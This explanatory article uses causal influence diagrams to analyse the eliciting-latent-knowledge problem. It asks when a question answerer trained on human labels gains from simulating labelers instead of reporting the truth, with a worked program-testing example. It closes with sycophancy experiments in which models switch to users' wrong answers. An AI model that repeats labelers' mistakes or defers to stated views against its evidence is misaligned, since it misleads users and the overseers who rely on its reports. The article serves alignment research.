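# Causal influence diagrams and a question answerer's incentive to model its human labelers

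## What does it mean for a question answerer to model its labelers?

Developers commonly train an AI system to answer questions by comparing its answers with labels that people supply. This works as long as the people know the right answers. It becomes unreliable when the system has information the people lack, or can infer more from the same information, because a label only records what somebody concluded. A system that scores well may have learned to report the facts, or it may have learned to report what its labelers would believe. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision and its causes and effects, can be used to work out which of these a given training set-up rewards.

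*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its usual name, often shortened to ELK. Its example is the SmartVault, a building where an AI system operates sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. A learned predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People favour the plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the footage. So the developers add a second output, a reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

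Two different reporters would do well in that training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's picture of the situation into the terms people use. A "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude, and answers with that. The two agree on all the easy cases, so their training loss is identical, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training should find one before the other. Labeling errors favor the human simulator, because it scores better by reproducing them.

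The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two possible worlds to show where the two reporters differ. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show it in place. The footage is the same in both worlds, so the human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

Two more general terms express the same ideas beyond the vault example. An *honest answerer* reports the value it thinks most probable, while a *labeler simulator* reports what the labeler would believe.

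### A program, its tests and its trace

In a much smaller case than the vault, we can count everything. A company trains an answerer to say whether programs are sound or broken. The labeler is an engineer who sees the results of a test suite and believes a program is sound exactly when it passes. The answerer sees the test results and also an execution trace, a step-by-step log of the program's run that shows whether the program is in fact sound. The case is a variant of one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), where an engineer labels snippets of code, some of which contain failures too subtle for the engineer to spot. The proportions here are invented for illustration.

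| Share of programs | Fact | Tests | Labeler's belief and label | Honest answer | Labeler simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | sound | pass | sound | sound | sound |
| 30% | broken | fail | broken | broken | broken |
| 10% | broken | pass | sound | broken | sound |

The honest answerer and the labeler simulator disagree only about the broken programs that pass, which make up one program in ten. If the training set left these programs out, it would not distinguish the two answerers, just as the vault's easy cases do not distinguish the two reporters. If the training set includes them, their labels are wrong, and only the simulator's answers match those labels.

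It matters that the trace is evidence the engineer cannot use. Friedl and colleagues call a variable "latent" for someone who cannot observe it directly, and in ELK that person is whoever asks the questions. One of their examples is Neptune, which was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Before then, astronomers had inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Their other example is a drone that streams raw laser-ranging data to its human operator. The operator receives all the data but cannot interpret it, while the drone's software calculates the size and distance of objects from it. Similarly, the trace might never reach the engineer's screen, or it might appear there as ten million unreadable lines.

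### Drawing the situation as a graph

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do when it optimises a given objective. A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with no cycles, in which every arrow stands for a causal influence. Each variable is one of three types. *Chance nodes* are facts about the world that the system does not choose, *decision nodes* are the system's choices, and *utility nodes* are the quantities it tries to maximise. No arrows leave a utility node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is called an *information link*, and it means that the system has that variable's value when it decides.

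The graph for the labeling problem applies these definitions, but neither paper includes quite this graph. Friedl and colleagues use a single evaluator node, which the table splits into a belief and a label so that we can ask about the belief separately.

| Node | Type | In the program example | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the question | chance | "Is this program sound?" | nothing |
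| Y, the queried fact | chance | sound or broken | nothing |
| X, the private evidence | chance | the execution trace | Y |
| H, the shared evidence | chance | the test results | Y |
| B, the labeler's belief | chance | what the engineer concludes | H |
| L, the label | chance | the verdict the engineer enters | B |
| D, the answer | decision | "sound" or "broken" | Q, X, H |
| U, the score | utility | 1 if D equals L, otherwise 0 | D, L |

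The fact produces both kinds of evidence (Y→X and Y→H). The shared evidence produces the labeler's belief, which produces the label (H→B→L), and the label and the answer together determine the score (L→U and D→U). The labeler also needs to know the question, but the graph omits an arrow from Q to B because the example has only one question, so the arrow would add no information.

The diagram has no arrow from the fact, Y, to the score, U. Apart from paths through the answer itself, the fact can affect the score only through the test results and what the engineer concludes from them. The missing arrow reflects what Friedl and colleagues treat as the defining constraint of the problem, that developers cannot write a training objective that depends directly on something they do not observe. In their example, a weather reporter's developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind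 but none of sunshine. They can check an answer about temperature against their records, but not one about sunshine.

There is also no arrow from D to B or L, which means the engineer chooses a label without seeing the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws ordinary supervised learning the same way, with labels that the system's output does not affect. If the engineer read the answer first, the graph would have to be different. According to the same paper, a path of arrows should lead from one variable to another if and only if changing the first from outside could change the second. The unreadable trace therefore gets no arrow into B, because rewriting every line of it would not change the engineer's opinion.

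### Policies and interventions

A *policy* is a rule that takes what the answerer observes, here Q, X and H, and returns an answer, possibly with some randomness. Once someone fixes a policy and fills in the probabilities for the other nodes, the whole diagram has a definite probability distribution. An *optimal policy* is one that makes the expected score as high as any policy can. With a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise,

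E[U] = P(D = L),

so a policy is optimal when no other policy matches the label more often.

Optimality is an idealisation, and so is the assumption that the system pursues a score at all. After training, developers usually freeze the system and give it no more rewards. Everitt and colleagues accept that the utility is then a kind of fiction, but defend it because the system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward. They also concede that this kind of analysis reveals little about systems with limited reasoning power or about inputs designed to confuse them. The as-if description may also fail on new kinds of cases, since two different goals may have fitted the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues base an impossibility theorem on this ambiguity.

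An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves every other mechanism in the graph unchanged. Setting H to "pass" is written do(H = pass). If somebody tampers with the test suite so that it prints "pass" for every program, the engineer will believe that all of them are sound. But the programs have not changed, so the probability that a given program is sound stays at 60%. Observing a pass under the untouched test suite, by contrast, raises that probability to about 86%, because 70 programs in 100 pass and 60 of those are sound.

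Influence in a CID travels only along *directed paths*, which follow the arrows forward all the way, like H→B→L→U. Information can also travel backwards along the arrows. Everything we derive from a CID depends on this asymmetry. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example that wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain.

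### d-separation

*D-separation* is the standard test for whether learning one variable can provide new information about another, given what is already known. It checks whether the known variables block every path between the two, whichever way the arrows point. Three patterns of arrows can occur along a path, and each has its own rule for when it is blocked.

In a *chain*, such as H→B→L, knowing the middle node blocks the path. Suppose the engineer occasionally clicks the wrong button. The test results help predict the label because they indicate what the engineer believes. They add nothing for someone who already knows what the engineer believes, because they don't help predict when the engineer will misclick.

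A *fork* has a common cause in the middle, as in X←Y→H, and again knowing the middle node blocks the path. The trace and the test results go together, because both depend on whether the program is sound. If the trace is clean the tests always pass, and if it contains a fault they fail three times in four. But tell an observer that the program is broken and the trace has nothing to add: the chance of a pass is 25% whatever the log contains. (A real trace would say a good deal about which tests a broken program gets through. One could put that in with an extra node for the type of bug. The simplification costs little here, since the answerer has the test results in front of it anyway.)

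A *collider* is a node where two arrows meet, and it follows the opposite rule. It blocks the path unless you know its value or the value of something downstream of it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses an example from Judea Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. But once you know the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could explain the alarm. The same is true if you know only that the security company called, because the call is a consequence of the alarm.

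The labeling graph has a collider at the score, L→U←D. Suppose an observer knows that the tests passed and that the answer was "sound". The observer can't tell from these two facts whether the engineer's mouse slipped this time. If the observer then learns that the score was 0, they can conclude that the mouse slipped.

Let Z be the set of known variables. Z d-separates two other variables when it blocks every path between them. Two variables that Z d-separates are independent given Z, whatever probabilities one puts into the graph. Without d-separation, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent, but a particular choice might not. Results derived from the graph alone therefore tend to take the form "this incentive cannot arise" or "this incentive can arise", and finding out whether a possible incentive does arise requires numbers like those in the program example.

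### Three things that "modelling the labeler" can mean

People who worry that an answerer will "model its labelers" may mean any of three things, and an answerer can do one without the others.

The question answerer may *use information about the labeler's belief*. The labeler simulator does this by inferring the engineer's conclusion from the test results and answering accordingly. A high correlation between answers and beliefs does not show that an answerer uses this information. In the program example, the honest answerer agrees with the engineer about 90% of programs only because both respond to the same programs. An intervention can distinguish the two cases. If we change a broken program's test results from "fail" to "pass" without changing the trace, the labeler simulator switches its answer from "broken" to "sound", while the honest answerer's answer stays the same because it relies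 on the trace.

Modeling the labeler may also mean *influencing the labeler's belief*, choosing answers for what they will lead the engineer to think. That requires a directed path from D to B, and the graph has none because the engineer formed the belief before the answer was given. The literature formalizes both meanings, with conditions that one can check on a graph. Value of information and response incentives correspond to using the belief, and control incentives correspond to influencing it.

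Or it may *contain an internal model of how the belief arises*, in which some part of the network represents the engineer, what the engineer looks at, and how the engineer reasons from it. A CID cannot show whether it does, because the policy in a CID is only a table of inputs and outputs, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same table. An answerer that had memorised the rule "say 'sound' if the tests pass" would behave exactly like the labeler simulator in the program example without representing anyone.

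An honest answerer may also need a fairly detailed model of its labelers. Christiano and colleagues picture both the AI system and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a graph of probabilistic dependencies among variables, but with different variables in each. The predictor's net might have a node for what occupies each point in space, while the human's might have one for "where the diamond is". To answer honestly, the reporter has to translate from one to the other, so it must have learned what people mean by their terms. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this mapping as the core difficulty. Finding a representation of human concepts inside a network would therefore not show that the network is a labeler simulator, since that depends on whether it uses the representation to predict a labeler's conclusion or to express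 its own.

### Honest answers and truthful answers

Honesty also needs separating from truth. Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it states the actual value of Y. They call it *honest* if it states the value that the answerer itself considers most probable. To make sense of "considers", they give the answerer a causal model of its own, written M^A, which may differ from the true model of the environment, and take its beliefs to be the probabilities in M^A. In the notation of the labeling graph, the answer D = y is honest if and only if, for every other possible value y′,

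P_A(Y = y | Q, X, H) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | Q, X, H),

where P_A is probability according to the answerer's own model. The definition assumes that this model has the same variables as the real environment and that the answerer is never wrong about what it observes. It is also a definition for flat assertions. An answerer that gives "sound" an 86% chance is honest when it says "sound", and this standard does not ask it to mention the other 14%.

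Their example of how someone can be honest and still say something false is a football referee who must call offside from his linesmen's reports. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but once they wrongly report that a player is offside, and the referee calls offside. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his place could have done better, because he never received the information he needed. A second referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that somebody has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal is onside, he discounts the report and rules the goal out. He is also honest, since he says what he believes, but his call is false because his model of the world is bad.

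In the program example, the trace shows the true answer, so for an answerer that reads it correctly, the honest answer is always the truthful one. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent's observations always suffice to identify the true value of Y, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct and its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof covers almost all environments in which the decision affects only the score and the best decision depends on the state of the world. Its last step is that a more capable agent has a more accurate model, and once that model assigns the true value a probability above one half, no other value can be the best guess.

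Without the trace, the answerer is in the same position as the first referee. When the tests pass, "sound" is the most probable value at 86%, so an honest answerer says "sound" and is wrong about ten of the seventy programs that pass. Its answers then match the labeler simulator's on every program. The two differ in this example only because the trace gives the answerer evidence that the engineer cannot use. If the engineer drew the wrong conclusion from some test results, they could differ even without the trace.

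Honesty is more reasonable to ask for than truth, since any answerer can be honest however little information it has. Developers usually cannot see what a system believes, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but rewarding truth would work instead. Friedl and colleagues imagine a video official who checks every call after the match and never errs. A referee rewarded for each call the official confirms does best by saying whatever he thinks most likely, so honesty is his best policy even though some of his calls will be wrong. The program example has no such official, and the answerer's score depends on whether its answer agrees with the engineer's label, which is false for one program in ten.

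## If labels are fixed before the answer is seen, what does the answerer gain from the labeler's belief?

In the program example, an honest answerer misses out on a tenth of the available score because it loses a point on every broken program that passes its tests.

The proportions are invented, and this disadvantage might disappear with other proportions or if the answerer had better private evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove theorems that separate what depends on the proportions from what follows from the arrows alone. They cover any CID with a single decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning. Their examples are a university's grade predictor and a content recommender, so the application to the labeling graph below goes beyond what they wrote.

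### The private evidence adds nothing to the score

An observation is *material* if taking it away from the decision-maker lowers the best expected score. Suppose the answerer loses the test results but keeps the trace. If the trace is clean, the tests passed and the label is "sound". If the trace is faulty, the tests failed in three cases out of four, so "broken" is the better guess. That guess matches the label for 30 of the 40 broken programs in every hundred. The best score falls from 100% to 90%, so the test results are material. If the answerer instead loses the trace but keeps the test results, it can still match every label, so the trace is not material.

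Materiality depends on the numbers, but a related property depends only on the graph. An observation W is *nonrequisite* if the answer and the other observations together d-separate it from the score:

W ⊥ U | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {W}

Here Pa(D) denotes the parents of the decision, which are the answerer's observations Q, X and H. An observation that fails this test is *requisite*. The known variables include the answer D because the test is whether W gives any further information about the score once the answerer has chosen an answer. Without D in the set, every observation would seem informative just because it affects which answer the answerer gives.

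To test the trace, take Q, H and D as known and look at every path from X to U. There are four.

- X→D→U runs through the answer, and knowing D blocks it.
- X→D←H→B→L→U has a collider at D. Knowing D opens the path there, but H is the middle of a fork further along, and knowing H blocks it.
- X←Y→H→B→L→U runs from the trace back to the fact and forward through the test results to the label. H blocks it.
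- X←Y→H→D→U also runs through H, which blocks it.

So the trace is nonrequisite. The same conclusion follows from a line of algebra. If the answerer sees trace x and test results h and gives the answer d, its chance of scoring is

P(L = d | X = x, H = h) = P(L = d | H = h),

because the label depends on the program only through what the engineer saw. The best answer is the most probable label given h, whatever x may be. A more revealing trace would not change this, and neither would a more capable answerer that drew more out of it. Better private evidence can make honest answers more accurate, but it cannot raise the best score.

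The test results are requisite because the path H→B→L→U stays open when only Q, X and D are known. The question Q is nonrequisite only because the example has a single question. With several questions, the engineer's belief would depend on which one was asked, and the extra arrow from Q to B would make Q requisite.

The *minimal reduction* of a graph is what remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. In the labeling graph, H→D is the only link into the answer that survives. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the surviving links. The idea is to alter an optimal policy that reads the trace so that it treats every trace as faulty. Its answers may change, but its expected score cannot, because the trace has no bearing on the label once the test results are known.

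Deleting several links at once needs care, because two observations can be worthless singly but valuable together. Suppose the answerer gets two identical printouts of the test report and no other copy. Losing one printout doesn't lower its score, but losing both lowers it by ten points. The graphical test counts both printouts as requisite, even though neither is material, because knowing one leaves the other connected to the label through the report they both copy. Everitt and colleagues show that the nonrequisite links can all be deleted together.

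"Nonrequisite" means that the answerer cannot gain from the trace. An optimal answerer may still use the trace, because when two answers are equally likely to match the label, it can choose between them on any basis.

### The answer responds to the fact and not to the belief

Gaining from a variable and changing with it are separate matters. To define the latter, Everitt and colleagues use a model in which each chance node is a fixed function of its parents and a noise term of its own. Write ε for all the noise terms together. With ε held constant, one can ask what the answer for this very program would have been if somebody had set a variable V to the value v. A policy *responds* to V if the answer would have differed for some v and some ε:

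D_v(ε) ≠ D(ε).

A variable V has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to an intervention on V. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, points out that the intervention comes after the policy is in place, so the policy itself cannot adapt to it. If the way labelers form their beliefs changed before training, training could lead to a different policy.

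A graph *admits* a response incentive on V if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from V to D. "Admits" means that some choice of functions and probabilities for the graph produces the incentive. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give an equivalent test on the original graph, which requires that V lead to a requisite observation.

In the labeling graph, the only surviving link into the answer (D) comes from the test results (H), and the only arrow into H comes from the queried fact (Y). The graph therefore admits response incentives on H and Y, but not on the trace or the labeler's belief (B). Even in the original graph, B has no directed path to D, because its only outgoing arrow leads to the label, which leads to the score. If a colleague convinces the engineer that a certain program is broken, the label changes but the answer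 stays the same.

An optimal answerer can still simulate its labeler, even though every optimal answer responds to the truth and none has to respond to the labeler's belief. In the program example, the optimal answer matches the engineer's belief about every program, including those where the belief is false, because the test results cause both the answer and the belief. The answer responds to the truth only through the test results, since a broken program usually fails its tests. An honest answerer also responds to the truth and not to the belief, so checking those two variables would not distinguish the two answerers. Distinguishing them requires an intervention on the evidence, such as changing the test results while leaving the trace alone.

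Carey and colleagues, discussing a recommender that might manipulate its users, warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if other variables can act as proxies for it. The test results are a perfect proxy for the labeler's belief in the program example, and a good one whenever most labelers reason alike. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the formal understanding of proxies as an open question, so there is no ready-made criterion for handling them.

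Everitt and colleagues mainly use response incentives to study fairness, and the concept suits that problem. In their grade-prediction example, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's later grades. If the predictor sees the high school, it may be that every optimal policy responds to race. If the designers remove that input, no optimal policy has to. The absence of a response incentive matters there because their standard of fairness is whether changing a student's race would change the prediction. With labels, the worry is that the answer will agree with the labeler's belief when that belief is wrong, which can happen without the answer responding to the belief.

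### What the labeler's belief would be worth

The *value of information* of a variable is the gain in the best achievable score from observing it before deciding. To find it, draw an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already, and compare the best score with the link to the best score without it:

VoI(B) = max E[U] with B→D − max E[U] without B→D.

The definition of value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since adding a link from the variable to the decision would otherwise create a cycle. The labeler's belief qualifies because the labeler forms it before seeing the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits positive value of information for a variable if and only if the variable is requisite once the link is added. The belief is requisite because the path B→L→U stays open whatever else the answerer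 knows, so the graph admits positive value of information for it.

The queried fact, Y, does not meet the criterion, because H blocks every path from Y to the label even when a link from Y to D is added. An answerer that already has the test results therefore gains nothing from learning whether the program is sound, whatever probabilities are assigned to the graph.

| Variable | Can it have value of information? | Can it have a response incentive? |
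|---|---|---|
| Y, the queried fact | no | yes, through the test results |
| X, the private evidence | no | no |
| H, the shared evidence | yes | yes |
| B, the labeler's belief | yes | no |

The grade predictor shows the same split between the two columns. Race can have a response incentive but no value of information when the predictor sees the high school, since the school already provides all the information about race that is relevant to grades. If the predictor does not see the school, race can have value of information but has no response incentive. Everitt and colleagues treat positive value of information as an early warning, because a predictor that later gained access to the variable, perhaps through an unanticipated correlation, would use it.

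In the original program example, the labeler's belief has no value of information, even though it meets the graphical criterion. Every engineer judges a program by its test results, so the engineer's belief can already be predicted from the results the answerer has seen. The belief would have some value if 20% of the engineers believed that every program is broken and the answerer had no information about which engineer would label which program.

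When the tests fail, both kinds of engineer write "broken", and the answerer can match them every time. That covers 30% of programs. When the tests pass, 80% of the engineers write "sound" and 20% write "broken". The best answer is "sound", which matches four labels in five. The best score without knowing the belief is therefore

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86.

An answerer that knew the belief could repeat it and score 1.0, so the belief has a value of information of 0.14.

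| Engineers | Answerer | Labels matched | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| all go by the tests | honest | 90% | 100% |
| all go by the tests | labeler simulator | 100% | 90% |
| 20% call everything broken | honest | 80% | 100% |
| 20% call everything broken | labeler simulator, guessing the belief | 86% | 90% |
| 20% call everything broken | labeler simulator, told the belief | 100% | 80% |

The last two rows show that extra information can make an optimal answerer less accurate. Once it knows its labeler is an engineer who calls everything broken, it calls sound programs broken too. Its score rises by 14 points, but its accuracy falls by 10. An answerer that can read the labeler's opinion in the prompt is in much the same position.

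The value of information measures what the answerer still has to gain from learning the labeler's belief, not the pressure against honesty. Let s be the share of engineers who call everything broken, up to one half. Knowing the belief then adds 0.7s to the answerer's score, while an honest answerer scores 0.1(1 − 2s) below the best policy that doesn't know the belief. As the engineers become harder to predict, the first quantity grows and the second shrinks. With s = 0, the answerer can already predict the belief perfectly, so learning it adds nothing, yet the honest policy still falls ten points short. With s = 0.5, knowing the belief adds 35 points and the honest policy loses nothing, because either answer to a program that passes has an even chance of matching the label. The honest policy is then optimal, but many other policies tie with it.

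### If the answerer sees less, or the labeler sees more

The private evidence has no value to the answerer only because the answerer sees everything that the engineer's belief depends on, apart from the engineer's own quirks. If the developers withhold the test report from the answerer, the link H→D is deleted, the path X←Y→H→B→L→U opens, and the trace becomes requisite. The best policy is then the honest one worked out earlier for an answerer without test results. It calls programs with clean traces sound and programs with faulty traces broken, and it matches 90% of the labels.

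But the answerer is using the trace to guess what the tests showed, and its answers are honest only because broken programs usually fail the tests. If the test suite caught one broken program in four instead of three in four, most programs with faulty traces would pass and get the label "sound". Calling every program sound would then be the best policy, matching 90% of the labels, while the honest policy would match 70%.

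If the answerer sees only part of the report, its best answer is the most probable label given the trace and that part. The trace improves the answer only if it helps the answerer infer the missing results. A detailed trace might show exactly which tests a program would pass, and an answerer that could work this out would reconstruct the parts of the report that the developers withheld. With the original test suite, it would again match every label, including the engineer's mistakes. Hiding the shared evidence therefore offers little protection against an answerer capable enough to infer it.

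Showing the labeler more changes the graph in a more helpful place. If the engineer finds out whether each program is sound, the graph gains an arrow from Y to B. The new path X←Y→B→L→U bypasses the test results, so knowing them does not block it. All the labels are now true, though the score still rewards agreement with the engineer. An honest answerer matches all of them, while an answerer that goes by the tests matches 90%. Using the trace adds ten points, so every optimal policy responds to it.

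### How much an "admitted" incentive tells us

The graphical criteria give their firmest conclusions when they rule out an incentive. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes them as complete for single decisions, meaning that they rule out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so.

A positive result is much weaker. Everitt and colleagues note that an open path to the score does not guarantee that an observation is useful, because the observation might change the expected score without making a better decision possible. Their proof therefore builds a model in which the observation does help. In that model, the decision-maker scores 1 for matching a hidden sign, plus or minus, and −1 for getting it wrong. It can always work out the sign with the observation, but its average score without the observation is zero whatever it does.

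Ordinary cases can differ greatly from this construction. Suppose the engineer learns the truth about a random 30% of programs and relies on the tests for the rest. The diagram has an arrow from Y to B, and the trace is requisite. But when a broken program passes its tests, the engineer still labels it "sound" 70% of the time. An answerer that relies on the tests matches 97% of labels, while an honest one matches 93%. The trace does not help an optimal answerer until the engineer learns the truth about more than half the programs.

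In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that graphical criteria can overestimate incentives. But they suggest that a theorem by Christopher Meek could probably be adapted to incentives. Under that theorem, almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent if the graph allows it. Their suggestion looks too hopeful for an answerer that must choose between "sound" and "broken". In that example, the trace is worth nothing for every share of informed labels from zero to one half, and small changes to the other proportions would not alter that. The suggestion is more plausible where the answerer reports a probability and the scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, since any dependence on the label would then change the best report.

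The graph also cannot show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limit of their results, along with the need to know the causal structure in advance. They consider the second limit less serious for designed systems, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices. The strength of the incentive matters a good deal for labels. The labeling graph looks the same whether the tests mislead the engineer about one program in ten or one in a million. If they mislead the engineer about one in a million, an honest answerer loses a millionth of the score, and the training set may not contain any program that would reveal the loss.

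### Optimal policies and trained networks

These criteria describe optimal policies, which no training method guarantees. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues call the assumption of perfect rationality "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent, and so as informative about what a system is striving towards. On that view, the results for the labeling graph are more informative about highly capable answerers than about weak ones. A weak network might answer from the trace, and lose points for it, because it never learned to predict the engineer.

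Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that computational constraints and the choice of learning algorithm also affect behaviour. A network might learn whichever rule is easier and never find the one that scores highest. It is hard to guess which rule this would favour, because using the test results could be simpler or harder for a given network than reading the trace.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues observe that an agent's incentives often depend as much on its beliefs as on the facts. An answerer that wrongly believed its engineers could read traces would answer honestly and expect a perfect score. Training would penalise the answers that resulted from this mistake only if the training set included broken programs that pass.

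If the trace and the tests never disagreed in training, following either would be optimal, and we could learn little from the incentive analysis about which one the answerer would follow. Neither the trace nor the test results would have a response incentive, because for each there is an optimal policy that ignores it. Only the fact itself would still have one. Friedl and colleagues consider it natural, though undesirable, for an agent to generalise to new cases by giving answers that people would judge to be true.

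## What changes when the prompt reveals what the labeler believes?

People who ask an AI system a question often say what they think the answer is. An engineer might write, "The tests pass, so I'm fairly sure this program is sound. Can you confirm?" If that engineer also supplies the label, the prompt reveals which label to expect.

The labeling graph needs one more node, S, for the labeler's stated view. It has an arrow into it from the belief and an information link from it to the answer (B→S→D). For simplicity, we assume that engineers always say what they believe. S is requisite if there is an open path from it to the score when Q, X, H and D are known. The path S←B→L→U is open because none of those known variables lies on it. The link from S to the answer therefore stays in the minimal reduction, which now contains a directed path from the belief to the answer. As a result, the extended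 graph admits a response incentive on the belief, which the original graph ruled out. The trace is still nonrequisite.

Whether the incentive arises depends on the labelers. If every engineer goes by the tests, the statement only repeats what the test results imply, and an answerer can ignore it without matching fewer labels. If a fifth of the engineers call everything broken, knowing the belief is worth the 0.14 calculated earlier. Of every 100 programs, 56 pass their tests and come with the statement "sound", while 14 pass and come with "broken". To match all the labels, an answerer has to say "sound" about the 56 and "broken" about the 14. Every optimal policy therefore defers to the engineer about programs that pass.

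Suppose a sound program passes its tests, an engineer who judges programs by their tests says it is sound, and the answerer agrees. A colleague then wrongly convinces the engineer that the program is broken, which is the intervention do(B = broken). The program, the trace and the test results stay the same, but the engineer's statement changes to "broken", and so does every optimal answerer's answer. In the original graph, the same intervention changed the label but not the answer. If the colleague convinced the engineer that every program was broken, 56 answers in 100 would change, 48 from true to false and 8 from false to true.

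The score constrains the policy less when a program fails. Both kinds of engineer believe that a failing program is broken, so training never pairs a failed test with the statement "sound". Given that pair, one optimal policy would repeat the statement and another would answer according to the tests. The difference would matter after deployment, when a user might well insist that a failing program is fine.

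### Deference as a kind of unfairness

Everitt and colleagues connect response incentives to *counterfactual fairness*, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if changing the attribute would not change the probability of any decision:

P(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = P(D = d | pa, a).

Here pa is what the decision-maker observes, a is the person's actual attribute, and D_a′ is the decision the same policy would have made if the attribute had been a′. The equation has to hold for every decision, every pair of attribute values and every set of observations that can occur. By the theorem, A has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair towards A.

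This needs a proof, because fairness is defined by probabilities, while a response incentive concerns individual decisions. Suppose a policy settles ties by tossing a coin, and heads means "accept" for one group and "reject" for the other. Each group has an even chance, so the policy is fair, yet changing someone's group would reverse the decision for that toss. The proof removes the randomness. If an optimal policy is fair, the set of decisions it might make in a given situation is the same whatever the value of the attribute A. We can then define a new policy that ranks all possible decisions in a fixed order and always chooses the earliest one in that set. The new policy is still optimal, since it only makes decisions the old one might have made, and it never responds to A, so A has no response incentive. Conversely, if some optimal policy never responds to A, changing A cannot alter its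 probabilities, so the policy is fair.

In the grade-prediction example, the graph allows a response incentive on race when the predictor receives the applicant's high school as an input. If that incentive arises, no optimal policy is fair. The predictor also receives each applicant's gender, which is unrelated to grades in this example. It could treat men and women differently, but doing so would not improve its predictions.

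Everitt and colleagues do not apply the theorem to labelers, but the attribute need not be race or gender. The labeler's belief can take the place of race, and the statement can take the place of the high school. When a fifth of the engineers call everything broken, every optimal answerer is counterfactually unfair with respect to the belief, because it judges the same program differently for engineers with different opinions. Without the statement, this kind of unfairness is impossible, since no directed path leads from the belief to the answer. The counterpart of gender would be an opinion in the prompt from a bystander who labels nothing and knows only the test results. An answerer could defer to the bystander, but doing so would not raise its score.

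The comparison with counterfactual fairness fails when the labeler knows something the answerer does not. Counterfactual fairness forbids a response to race even if race would improve the prediction, but an honest answerer should use an opinion that is good evidence. In the extended graph, the engineer's opinion is never good evidence, because the engineer learns about the program only from test results that the answerer has also seen. Suppose instead that the engineer learns the truth about 30% of programs and relies on the tests for the rest, and that the answerer has no trace. If the tests pass and the engineer says "broken", the program must be broken. This happens for 3% of programs, and an answerer that ignored the engineer would get all of them wrong.

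### Experiments that change only the stated view

Researchers call excessive deference to a user's views *sycophancy*. They usually measure it by asking a model the same question with and without an opinion in the prompt and counting how often the answer changes. In the graph, this is an intervention on S. The user in these experiments is normally fictitious and labels nothing, so the result shows a tendency the model already has, but not which incentive produced it.

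Perez and colleagues (2022) ran early tests on matters of opinion. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two stances the model supports, according to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) then tested five AI assistants on free-form text and examined, among other things, whether users' remarks swayed the assistants on factual matters.

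*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that they otherwise answered correctly. The prompt included a claim in favour of the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. All four models sometimes switched to the user's answer. They switched more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool, and less often when it came from an unspecified third party.

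In another comparison, half the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and for these the prompt suggested the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it is also much harder to correct.

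Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give a user's assertion too much weight as evidence, and that approval-seeking explains less than people suppose. In a supporting experiment, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, with factual correctness determining the score in both cases. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. A separate task confirmed that the models had understood who would see what.

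This is evidence against the idea that the model works out who is judging it and adjusts its answer to suit them. It is much weaker evidence against the account in the graph. Training that rewarded agreement with stated views could produce a simple habit of agreeing, with no representation of an audience, and that habit would persist with a private grader.

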